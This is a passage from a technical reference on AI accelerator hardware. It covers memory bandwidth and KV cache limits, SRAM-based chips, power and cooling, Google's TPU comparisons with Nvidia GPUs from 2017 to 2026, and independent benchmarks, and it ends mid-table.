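Fast matrix units are most useful in training, prefill and image recognition. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a performance model for teaching, models the image classifier ResNet-50 on an H100 as compute-bound even in batches as small as eight images, because the network applies each weight at many positions in an image. Jouppi and colleagues had already found that image networks were compute-bound on the first TPU, while the other networks they tested were memory-bound.

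### The cache of past tokens

The example so far leaves out the key-value cache. For Llama 3-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache takes 160 KiB per token at 8 bits per number. Each of the model's 80 layers stores two sets of values per token, and each set has 8 heads of 128 numbers. The cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 1.34 GB.

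An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for seven such conversations after the weights are loaded. Ironwood can hold about 100 conversations and a B200 about 80. A single chip of any of the three types runs out of memory long before the batch is large enough to make it compute-bound.

More chips provide more memory, but they still have to read every user's cache for each new token. With 295 users, the caches total 396 GB, or 85% of the data read. As the batch grows further, the intensity levels off because each extra user adds about 140 billion operations and 1.34 GB of reading, or 104 operations per byte. Attention arithmetic raises that ratio by roughly 15%, but it remains far below 591 operations per byte.

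In *MLSYSIM*, decoding with a 7-billion-weight model levels off near 10 operations per byte and stays memory-bound at every batch size. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3-405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3 at a batch of 32. These figures are averages over a whole step. Within a single layer, the multiplications by weights can be compute-bound while attention is limited by memory, so a faster matrix unit shortens only part of the step.

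Model designers have shrunk the cache by more than chip designers have increased the speed of reading it. Llama 2-7B needs 2.1 GB of cache for 4,000 tokens at 16 bits, according to Patel and Singh. The slightly larger Llama 3-8B needs 0.54 GB, because several attention heads share one set of stored values. That fourfold cut exceeds the roughly 2.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth from the H100 to the B200. DeepSeek's models also compress the stored values, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design.

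### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. The design saves arithmetic, but any token may go to any expert, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

Routing tokens to experts also reduces the number of tokens each expert processes. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert receives one token in 32. A batch of 295 then gives it about nine tokens, so the chip does very little computation with each weight it reads. The operator would need a batch of more than 9,000 to give every expert 295 tokens. Only the largest services have that many simultaneous users, and the cache for 9,000 conversations would fill many chips.

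Demand on the experts is also uneven. When they sit on different chips, the chip with the busiest expert finishes last and the others wait for it. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for a new memory system, identifies this imbalance as the main reason synchronisation overhead is high when a model is split across chips to make it fit.

### SRAM and its price

Storing a model's weights in on-chip SRAM avoids the bandwidth limit of HBM. The original Groq chip reads its 0.23 GB of SRAM 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. But at 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 304 Groq chips for the weights alone. Storing the key-value cache and using more bits per number raises the count, up to 576 in Golden and colleagues' comparison. SRAM also leaves less chip area for arithmetic. By their figures, Groq needs about nine times as much silicon as the H100 for the same peak speed.

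If all 304 chips worked on every layer together, they would read the whole model in about 3 microseconds. But each chip would hold only part of every result, so the chips would have to exchange and combine the parts several times per layer. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in systems of more than 16 chips. For a model with 80 layers, the exchanges would take 360 microseconds per token, over 100 times as long as reading the model.

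Groq instead divides the layers among groups of chips, and each token passes through one group after another. This reduces the number of chips in each exchange, but only one group at a time can read weights for a given token. In Golden and colleagues' model of Llama 3.1-70B, Groq is among the best platforms for decode in speed and energy if communication takes no time, but other platforms do better with realistic communication.

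*Efficient LLM Inference* also compares hypothetical chips by output per watt. When they run Llama 3-70B on short texts and users accept slow answers, designs with DRAM produce nearly ten times as much per watt as those that rely on SRAM alone. The order can reverse at the highest speeds. An SRAM chip the size of a whole wafer can serve each user 1.6 times as fast as the HBM baseline, and it then produces at least ten times as much per watt. Nvidia researchers wrote the paper, and the company had an interest in the first result because its GPUs use HBM.

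Nvidia has since adopted SRAM too. Its Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to the company, and 256 chips fill a rack. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* gives the rack's speed as about 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. On these figures, the chip becomes compute-bound at only about four users, so it suits customers who pay for fast answers. The rack's 128 GB would hold the example model and about 43 conversations. Nvidia pairs the racks with Rubin GPUs, and the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer of a model.

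Google's TPU 8i uses both SRAM and HBM. Google Cloud advertises that the chip can host "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon", but for Llama 3-70B, its 384 MB of SRAM can hold the KV cache for only about 2,400 tokens. The cache for a long conversation would have to spread over many chips or stay mostly in HBM.

Ma and Patterson also suggest adding a stack of flash memory built like HBM. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB and deliver 1.6 TB per second, while an HBM4 stack of the same bandwidth holds 48 GB. A large model would then need fewer chips. Flash wears out with repeated writing, though, and takes microseconds to begin a read, so it could store the weights but not the cache.

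### When communication becomes the limit

Links between chips have their own roofline because they also carry a limited number of bytes per second. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two TPUs each do half of a matrix multiplication, send their partial sums to each other and add them. Arithmetic takes longer than the transfer only if each neuron has more than 8,755 inputs. A larger batch doesn't help, because it increases the arithmetic and the traffic in the same proportion. For this reason, the book gives a useful limit of between 8 and 32 chips for splitting a model's layers, depending on the model.

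That rule concerns bandwidth. During decode the messages are short, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay before each one arrives matters more than how many bytes the link can carry. No amount of memory bandwidth shortens this delay, so it limits what faster memory can achieve. Amdahl's law states the general rule. If an improvement makes a fraction f of the running time s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

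$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

When 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes per second share a model with 70 GB of weights, reading the weights takes 137 microseconds per token and the exchanges between chips take 360, as above. Reading is therefore 27.5% of the 497-microsecond total. If SRAM made reading 30 times faster, the whole system would run 1.36 times as fast, and even infinitely fast memory would only raise that to 1.38. Nvidia would gain more from better links. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds, the total would fall to 185 microseconds, and the same SRAM would then make the system run 3.5 times as fast again.

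These estimates come from a model with idealised hardware. It ignores software delays, for example, which would make the part that memory can't improve larger. The same law limits BERT's speedup from faster matrix multiplication to 2.6 times.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, transistors' power use fell in proportion to their area as they shrank, so power constrained chip designers less than it does now. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

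A transistor's switching power is proportional to the product of its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its clock frequency. If a new process makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4 and frequency rises by the same factor, so each transistor uses half as much power. A chip of the same size then has twice the transistors and runs 1.4 times as fast, but gives off the same heat.

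This stopped working in the mid-2000s because voltage could not keep falling. At low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely, and current leaks through it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10% at 100 nanometres. If voltage stays fixed in the example above, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the chip gives off twice the heat from the same area.

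Energy efficiency has continued to improve, but more slowly. According to the same paper, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, so the gain per decade fell from about 100-fold to about 13-fold. Makers could still add transistors, but they could no longer run all of them at full speed without overheating the chip. This made specialised circuits more attractive, because they do more work for the same heat.

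### Power density and cooling

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs consist of two pieces of silicon, each a little over 8 square centimetres, which is about the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives power ratings of 1,200 watts for the B200 and 1,400 for the B300. The B300 therefore gives off up to about 85 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate, although the memory beside the processor uses some of that power. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and has a single piece of silicon of similar size, so Nvidia increased total power by adding silicon, and the power per square centimetre has hardly changed.

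All of this heat has to leave through the chip's surface. Google cools Ironwood with liquid, which carries away more heat than air. Stacking the processor and memory would shorten the wires between them and raise bandwidth, but it would leave less surface through which to remove heat. One solution Ma and Patterson propose is to run the arithmetic units at a low clock speed and voltage. This would slow decode only slightly, since the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode.

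### Work per watt in a data centre

A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so its maximum output is that supply multiplied by the work it gets from each joule. As with the DGX H100, a chip's own rating covers only part of the power needed to run it. SemiAnalysis uses a rating of 1,200 watts for the B300, which is lower than the figure in Tom's Hardware. Adding the chip's share of the host computer, network and cooling brings the total to 1,900 watts. NVIDIA (2026) lists a server with eight B200s at up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1,800 watts per GPU.

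A site with 19 megawatts could therefore run 10,000 B300s. Suppose another chip is only 70% as fast but draws 1,100 watts, including everything around it. The site could run about 17,300 of those and do 21% more work, but its operator would have to buy and connect 73% more chips, and a single user might wait longer for an answer. The slower chip makes sense if electricity is scarcer than money or chips.

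Google doesn't publish Ironwood's power rating. XPU.pub estimates about 1 kilowatt per chip, based on Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. Ironwood's peak would then be 4.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 3.2 to 3.8 trillion for the B300, depending on which of its power ratings applies. That would be a lead of 20 to 40%, within the modest range that the energy accounts suggest for an accelerator over a current GPU. However, this compares only peak performance, and Google's 10 megawatts may include power for more than the chips.

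Chips' power ratings also overstate what they draw during decode. Golden and colleagues measured Nvidia's A100 and H100 drawing 50 to 60% of their rated power during decode and at least 75% during prefill. An operator who reserves the full rating for every chip leaves part of the power supply unused during decode, but must ensure that the chips never all peak together if they reserve less.

Several sources from 2026 treat power as a limit on growth. Ma and Patterson write that power often constrains data-centre capacity, along with space and carbon budgets. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. Supply can grow too, so rising consumption doesn't prove a shortage. Companies' use of power to describe the compute they buy and sell is more direct evidence. Golden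 and colleagues note that OpenAI announced its plans for AMD GPUs as 6 gigawatts of capacity, and Nvidia advertises its Groq 3 racks, used with Rubin GPUs, by their revenue per watt.

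## Chip makers' measurements, from the first TPU to the chips of 2026

In 2017 Google published measurements showing that its first TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU or CPU of the time and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The energy accounts and performance models above rule out a lead that large over a GPU with tensor cores. The measurements and the models can both be right, because Nvidia redesigned its GPUs after 2015. For chips that entered service in 2020, Google reported that its TPU was only 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast as Nvidia's GPU.

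### Six applications on three chips

Google's engineers had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran at almost no cost on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 they projected that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, speech recognition would double the computing those data centres needed. Jouppi and colleagues aimed to deliver ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money, and they designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. It could only do inference, so Google bought GPUs for training.

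The chip's 65,536 MAC units run at 700 MHz, which at two operations per MAC gives 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two GPU dies on Nvidia's K80 card. As Google ran it, that die could do 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The TPU had the slowest memory of the three, at 34 gigabytes per second, against 51 for the CPU and 160 for the GPU.

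The team tested six applications from Google's services that together represented 95% of the TPUs' work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of plain layers like the one in this reference's first example. Two were LSTMs, which work through a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same weights at many positions in an image; one of these came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. In the table, the roofline limit follows from the chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth.

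| Application | MACs per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured on the TPU | Speed relative to the K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 26.3 |

The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one application and no faster on another. On average, weighted by how much Google used each application, it was 15 times as fast as the K80 and 29 times as fast as the CPU. The headline range comes from these two averages.

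The range of 30 to 80 in work per watt has a similar origin, but it excludes the power of the host, the ordinary CPU server that a TPU or GPU plugs into. With the host included, the TPU's weighted work per watt was 16 times the K80's and 34 times the CPU's. Google justified the project with the larger figures, which suit a company deciding what to add to servers it already has. The smaller figures include more of the power that a whole rack draws. Both sets of figures apply to busy chips. At a tenth of full load, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power on one application, compared with 66% for the K80.

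### One application at 4% of peak

Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications. The first TPU can do 46 trillion multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second but read only 34 billion bytes of weights, so an application needs about 1,350 MACs per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. The 2017 paper gives this threshold in "operations", which *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a later article on the same measurements, defines as multiply-accumulates. LSTM0 performs only 64 MACs per byte, so the memory could supply weights for at most 2.2 trillion MACs per second, or 4.4 trillion operations if each MAC counts as two. LSTM0 reached 3.7 trillion operations per second, 4% of the chip's peak, and still ran eight times as fast as on the K80.

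CNN1's average is well above the threshold, but it reached only 15% of peak. The chip's matrix unit was active in fewer than half of all cycles, and about half of its cells held no useful weight during those cycles because some of the network's layers were too narrow to fill the grid. The chip spent another 35% of its time loading weights, mostly for four layers that perform just 32 MACs per byte, far below the threshold.

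Jouppi and colleagues also built a performance model and used it to test other designs. The model matched the chip's measured cycle counts to within 8% on average. In the model, raising the clock speed by 50% made almost no difference to performance, and a matrix unit twice as wide and twice as tall made the chip slightly slower. LSTM1, for example, has 600×600 matrices, which the real unit covers in nine steps that take 18 microseconds in total. The larger unit needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds.

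Giving the TPU GDDR5, the K80's type of memory, would have helped far more. It would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold, lowered the break-even point from 1,350 to 250, and increased the weighted average speed 3.9 times, or 3.2 times including the time spent exchanging data with the host. The team estimated that the change would add 10% to the die area and about 10 watts per chip. Google never built this version, so these gains are predictions, but they suggest that the first TPU beat the K80 despite its memory, and that its designers could have made it much faster with a part GPU makers already used.

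### How fair was the comparison?

The K80 was a reasonable comparison for Google's decision in 2015, but it reveals little about how the TPU compared with the GPUs on sale when the paper appeared. Google deployed the TPU in 2015, six months after Nvidia announced the K80, and both chips are 28 nm designs. Google had ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they did not check their internal memory for errors. By 2017, however, the K80 was two generations old. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, pointed out in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture, Kepler, in 2009.

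Google also ran the K80 with its boost mode off, which held it to 560 MHz instead of up to 875 MHz. Boost stays on long enough that Google would have had to provide permanent power and cooling for it, which would have meant fewer cards per server. In a test on LSTM1, boost made the K80 1.4 times as fast but raised its power use to 1.3 times the original level, so work per watt improved by only a tenth. The objection therefore applies mainly to the speed comparison.

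Number formats made a bigger difference. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU results were in floating point. The K80 did not support 8-bit arithmetic, but the CPU did, and when Google's engineers converted one application to use it, the application ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six applications had gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU in work per watt, excluding the host's power, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

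MLP0's deadline of 7 milliseconds also favoured the TPU. The K80 handled 13,461 requests per second in 6.7 milliseconds, or 36,465 in 8.3 milliseconds with a larger batch. The TPU handled 225,000 in 7 milliseconds and 280,000 in 10. A limit of 10 milliseconds would have cut the TPU's lead from 16.7 times to 7.7. Google set the deadline because its services had real users waiting, not to win the comparison. However, the developers of LSTM1 had asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014 before tightening it to 7.

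Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied with figures for a newer GPU, the Tesla P40, which Nvidia rates at 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* noted that the TPU was still almost twice as fast in that comparison and needed about a quarter of the power. By the makers' power ratings, the TPU's peak operations per watt were 66 times the K80's and 6.5 times the P40's. Nvidia had reduced the TPU's lead by nine-tenths by adding 8-bit arithmetic and moving from a 28 nm process to a 16 nm one, while the TPU still used a 28 nm process.

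Google answered that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. It also could not deploy the P40 because the chip, like Maxwell, lacked the necessary memory checks, so Google never ran the six applications on it. It is unknown how much of its peak performance the P40 could have delivered within a 7-millisecond deadline.

### Nvidia adopts the matrix unit

*A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* gives five reasons for the TPU's lead over the K80. The TPU has one processor, compared with the K80's 13, which makes deadlines easier to meet. It has a large two-dimensional multiplication unit, and its systolic design avoids most register accesses. It also uses 8-bit integers and leaves out features that neural networks don't need.

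Nvidia and Google each moved towards the other's design. A GPU maker could copy some of the TPU's features without giving up the GPU. Nvidia's P40 had 8-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 the company announced Volta, its first GPU with tensor cores. FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, which carries Nvidia's own text, puts Volta at 120 trillion operations per second and Google's second TPU at 45 trillion. Nvidia was therefore ahead in announced peak speed per chip within two years of the first TPU's deployment. According to Jouppi, Google's team had realised in late 2014 that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models, and it built the second TPU by adding matrix operations to a conventional vector processor.

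### The TPU v4 against the A100

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) made the next detailed comparison, this time between much more similar chips. The TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 both entered service in 2020, and both are 7 nm chips with matrix units. The speeds come from results that Google and Nvidia had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for systems of about 4,000 chips. Google's team measured the power separately on systems of 64 chips.

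| | A100 | TPU v4 | TPU v4's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 275 | 0.88 |
| Speed training BERT | | | 1.15 |
| Speed training ResNet | | | 1.67 |
| Power training BERT (watts) | 380 | 197 | 1.93 |
| Power training ResNet (watts) | 273 | 206 | 1.33 |

Google summarised this as 1.2 to 1.7 times the speed with 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. The TPU did about 2.2 times as much work per watt as the A100 on both BERT and ResNet. Multiplying Google's two top figures would give more than three, but they belong to different neural networks. The 2.2 figure is approximate because the speeds come from far larger systems than the power readings, and with 4,000 chips the connections between them affect the result as much as the chips do. The A100 power readings also came from Nvidia's monitoring software on rented Microsoft machines, while the TPU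 readings came from Google's own data centre.

A factor of 2.2 is more than the 1.5 that the Virgo simulations suggest for a better matrix unit alone, and memory accounts for part of the difference. The TPU v4 has 160 MB of SRAM for data, compared with 40 MB in the A100. When Jouppi and colleagues switched on 128 MB of the TPU's SRAM, work per watt on their production applications rose by 24%. They list three other likely causes but say they can't tell how much each contributes. The A100's register file is about 100 times larger than the TPU's because it serves many threads. Its small matrix units reuse each input 4 times, compared with 128 times in the TPU. Its die is also about 40% larger, so data may travel further.

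The A100 has a higher peak speed than the TPU v4, but the TPU v4 was faster in the tests. Nvidia quotes the A100's peak at its boost clock of 1,410 MHz, but the software that limits the chip's power held it to an average of 1,280 MHz on BERT. The lower clock alone reduces the A100's maximum speed to about 283 trillion operations per second, close to the TPU v4's 275 trillion. The paper reports a larger mismatch between peak and measured speed for Graphcore's IPU Bow accelerator. Its peak is only 10% below the TPU v4's, yet the TPU v4 trained the two networks 4.3 and 4.5 times as fast.

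Nvidia objected, as it had in 2017, that Google had picked an old GPU. Huang said the new H100 delivered four times the performance of the A100 (Curry, 2023, *Google Launches New AI Chips, Claims Faster Than NVIDIA*). Google's team replied in the paper that none of the three big clouds offered the H100 when the team did the research in 2022, and that it should be compared with the next TPU, made on a similar process. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. If Huang's figure held for the same work, the H100 would do about 2.3 times as much per watt as the A100, enough to roughly match the TPU v4 within one GPU generation.

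According to Google's paper, the TPU v4 also emits about 20 times less carbon than a rival chip in an average company's data centre. The chip accounts for a factor of 2, Google's more efficient buildings for about 1.4, and the clean electricity at its Oklahoma site for about 6.4. A GPU in the same building would also have the last two advantages.

### The chips of 2026

The table converts the makers' ratings to the same units and uses dense figures where possible. The years are those of release or announcement.

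| Chip | Year | 8-bit (quadrillion operations per second) | 4-bit | HBM or other DRAM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (GPU) | 2024 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 | 8 |
| Meta MTIA 2i | 2024 | 0.35 | none | 128 | 0.2 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 4.6 | none | 192 | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | over 5 | over 10 | 216 | 7 |
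| Google TPU 8t (training) | 2026 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 2026 | 5 or 10 | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin (GPU) | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
| AMD MI455X (GPU) | 2026 | 20 | 40 | 432 | 19.6 |

Several entries are inferred or uncertain. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only 4-bit peaks for Google's two new chips, the 8t and the 8i. It also says that the 4-bit format doubles the 8t's matrix throughput, which implies a peak of 6.3 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits. For the 8i, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives an 8-bit rating for a full group of 1,152 chips. That works out to 10.1 quadrillion per chip, the same number that Google lists as the 4-bit peak, so either the 8i is equally fast in both formats or one of the labels is wrong. Rubin's 35 quadrillion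 is Nvidia's figure for training, and AMD's ratings may not be strictly for dense operations.

On these figures, the fastest single chips of 2026 are GPUs. Rubin has 2.8 times the peak 4-bit throughput of the TPU 8t and more than three times its memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* also concludes that individual Nvidia GPUs are faster, but that Google has an advantage in scale because it connects 9,600 of the 8t chips in one group, while Nvidia's current systems stop at 576 GPUs. A company that can connect thousands of slower chips cheaply may not need the fastest one. These per-chip comparisons also don't adjust for differences in silicon area or power.

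The MTIA has the lowest ratings in the table. Meta designed it mainly for recommendation models and gave it the kind of memory found in phones and laptops, so its ratings reflect that workload more than Meta's skill.

XPU.pub finds that Ironwood and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which are closer in age, have about the same peak 8-bit throughput and power. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 40% lead per watt estimated earlier, which depends on Ironwood's unpublished power rating.

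### What the makers compare their chips with

Google's claims for its eighth generation are all relative to Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar for the 8t, up to 80% more inference performance per dollar for the 8i, and up to twice the performance per watt for both. These figures show improvement over Google's own earlier chip but don't compare either new chip with GPUs, and "up to" means they are best cases, not averages. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft already ran, but doesn't name that hardware.

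Changes in number format inflate some of these ratios. Vahdat writes that a full group of 8t chips delivers nearly three times the compute of the previous generation. He is comparing the 8t group's 121 quintillion operations per second at 4 bits with the older group's 42.5 quintillion at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the 8t group would reach about 60 quintillion, which is 1.4 times the older group's rate. Only customers whose models work at 4 bits get the larger gain.

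Google's figure for Ironwood's efficiency has the same problem. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* quotes Vahdat as saying that the chip is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as Google's first cloud TPU. Google's *Ironwood* defines efficiency as peak 8-bit operations per watt of rated power. But that first cloud TPU, the TPU v2, multiplied 16-bit numbers, and Google Cloud lists Ironwood's 16-bit peak as half its 8-bit peak. The gain would therefore be nearer 15 times if both chips were compared in a common 16-bit format. Comparisons with traditional supercomputers are even more misleading, as Data Center Dynamics points out, because supercomputer ratings count 64-bit operations.

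Customers' reports are closer to real use but harder to interpret. On Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units*, the trading firm Citadel Securities reports running research workloads 2 to 4 times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost. The page doesn't list the firm's previous hardware, and these gains would mean something very different over CPUs than over last year's GPUs.

A maker's specification is still useful as an upper limit, since no company has a reason to understate its chip's peak speed or memory bandwidth. Detailed papers like Google's two are more useful, because readers can recalculate the ratios and find the cases where the TPU lost its lead. But Google chose the workloads, the software and the competing chip in both papers, and published each years after deployment, when customers were already choosing between newer chips.

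### Cost to the maker and price to the buyer

Performance per dollar means something different for a company that designs its own chips than for one that buys or rents them. Jouppi says the first TPU delivered more than ten times the performance per dollar of the alternatives of its day, counting the hardware and its lifetime electricity. Google has never published the costs behind that figure. The figure compares what Google paid to have a TPU made with what it would have paid Nvidia for GPUs, a price that includes Nvidia's profit.

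Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A large cloud company spends $500 million developing its own accelerator, which is 80% as fast and costs $12,000 to make. If the company makes 100,000 of them, development adds $5,000 to each, for a total of $17,000. The accelerator then does 88% more work per dollar than a GPU bought at the selling price, but the GPU does 50% more work per dollar of manufacturing cost. The company saves money because it avoids the seller's markup, even though its chip is the worse design.

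The result also depends on volume and price. With only 10,000 chips, development would add $50,000 to the cost of each, and the accelerator would do about half as much work per dollar as the GPU. If the company charged outside customers $30,000 per chip, they would get only 7% more work per dollar than from the GPU, and the company would keep most of the benefit.

These prices are invented, but Huang made a related point in 2016, soon after Google revealed the TPU. According to CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google's AI chip*, he welcomed companies that wanted to build their own inference chips, and said data centres contained millions of servers whose owners would not build their own chips.

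## Independent benchmarks of accelerators against GPUs

Independent researchers can choose fairer workloads than chip makers do, but they can only test the chips they can get. Golden and colleagues, at Harvard and Meta, compared eight platforms in April 2026. They had one Cerebras wafer, one rack of 72 Groq chips and some older SambaNova racks, whose chips contain compute and memory units that software can rearrange for each model. They rented Google's TPU v5e and Habana's first-generation Gaudi in the cloud. The GPUs were Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300.

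### Fast answers for a few users

With few simultaneous requests, the Cerebras CS-3 generated each token from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, 4.4 times as fast as an H100. Groq was 3.3 times as fast as the H100, and SambaNova 2.1 times. The fast SRAM in the Cerebras and Groq chips suits decoding for a few users.

The team couldn't change the batch size on its Cerebras and Groq machines, so it modelled larger batches. For Llama-3.1-70B and texts of 128,000 tokens, the CS-3 leads in the model at small batch sizes. As batches grow, SambaNova, the MI300, the H100 and the TPU v5e join the efficient frontier, the set of platforms that no other beats on both speed and energy per token. Memory capacity probably explains much of the change. Patel and Singh calculate that the key-value cache for one conversation of that length takes up 42.9 GB at 16 bits, and a CS-3 has 44 GB of SRAM. With the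 larger Llama-3.1-405B, the H100 and the MI300 are on the frontier alongside the CS-3 even for a single user.

Groq's lead was much larger on single operations. It was 14 times as fast as the H100 at a matrix multiplication and 300 times as fast at a reciprocal square root, which networks use to rescale values. But it drew up to 18.6 times as much power as other platforms on the multiplication. If that ratio applies to the H100, Groq used about 30% more energy for the same multiplication.

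### What idle power costs

An accelerator that saves energy when busy can lose the saving while it waits for work. Suppose a machine draws a share *a* of its rated power when busy and a share *i* when idle, and is busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Compared with the same machine when it is always busy, each token then takes this many times as much energy:

$$1+\frac{i}{a}\cdot\frac{1-u}{u}$$

The first two columns of figures below are Golden and colleagues' readings. The last column gives the formula's result for a machine that is busy a quarter of the time, using the midpoint of any range they give.

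| Platform | Power during decode (share of rating) | Idle power (share of rating) | Energy per token when busy 25% of the time (always busy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 50–60% | 20% | 2.1 |
| AMD MI300 | 80% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Gaudi 1 | 45–60% | 30% | 2.7 |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 75% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 80% | 3.4 |

The CS-3 matches the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s when it is busy 34% of the time, which was rounded earlier to about a third. Those GPUs are rated at 22.4 kilowatts in total, about the same as one CS-3. By the formula, a CS-3 that is busy 34% of the time uses 2.55 times as much energy per token as it does at its best, so one that was always busy would need about 40% as much per token as the cluster.

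That calculation assumes the GPUs never idle. If they were also busy only 34% of the time, the CS-3 would still use about 40% less energy per token than the cluster. High idle power is therefore mainly a problem for an owner who could have kept GPUs busy with other work. GPUs are easier to keep busy because they run more kinds of programs.

### Old chips, online services and a doubtful formula

Several of the chips, including the H100, were out of date by 2026. Amazon's cloud offered only the first Gaudi, although Habana had released newer ones. Google's Ironwood has nine times the memory bandwidth of the TPU v5e. If decode speed for a few users rises in proportion to memory bandwidth, a B200 would take 42% as long per token as an H100, slightly less than SambaNova's 49%.

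The latency figures for Groq and SambaNova came from the companies' online services, so they include internet delay and any time spent in a queue. The companies also decide how many chips to use for each request. Golden and colleagues write that querying an online service alone isn't enough to characterise a system's performance. Their power readings for SambaNova came from the SN-30, a generation older than the SN-40 used for the latency result, and they had no power readings for the TPU.

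The modelled results also depend on a list of peak speeds that seems to mix different kinds of rating. The entries for the A100 and H100, 624 and 1,979 trillion operations per second, are twice those chips' dense 16-bit ratings, so they are either 8-bit figures or figures that assume the chip can skip zeros. The TPU v5e's entry, 197 trillion, is a dense 16-bit rating. The model could therefore overstate the GPUs' prefill speed relative to the TPU's by a factor of two. Decode is less affected because it depends on bandwidth.

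The energy used to move data between chips is the least reliable result. Golden and colleagues report that the CS-3 used 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system to send data 161 millimetres, but their chart's caption gives 74,433. Their printed formula also divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time.

Even the smaller ratio is implausible for the energy use of a busy link. At Dally's estimate of 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, sending a bit 161 millimetres takes 16 pJ. By that ratio, an H100 would use about 555,000 pJ per bit. Sending 300 gigabytes per second, which even the older A100 can do, would then take 1.3 megawatts, about 1,900 times the H100's rated power. Keeping data on one wafer does save energy, but these ratios don't reliably show how much.

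### A100 GPUs against TPU v6e

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares A100 GPUs in the Perlmutter supercomputer with Google's TPU v6e, a chip several years newer. It uses data from a Cornell project that collects detailed recordings of each run as well as the final time. The comparison averages all the runs of each workload on each platform.

| Workload | TPU speed relative to A100 | A100 time spent communicating | TPU time spent communicating |
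|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, inference | 2.0 | 38% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, inference | 2.0 | 36% | 16% |
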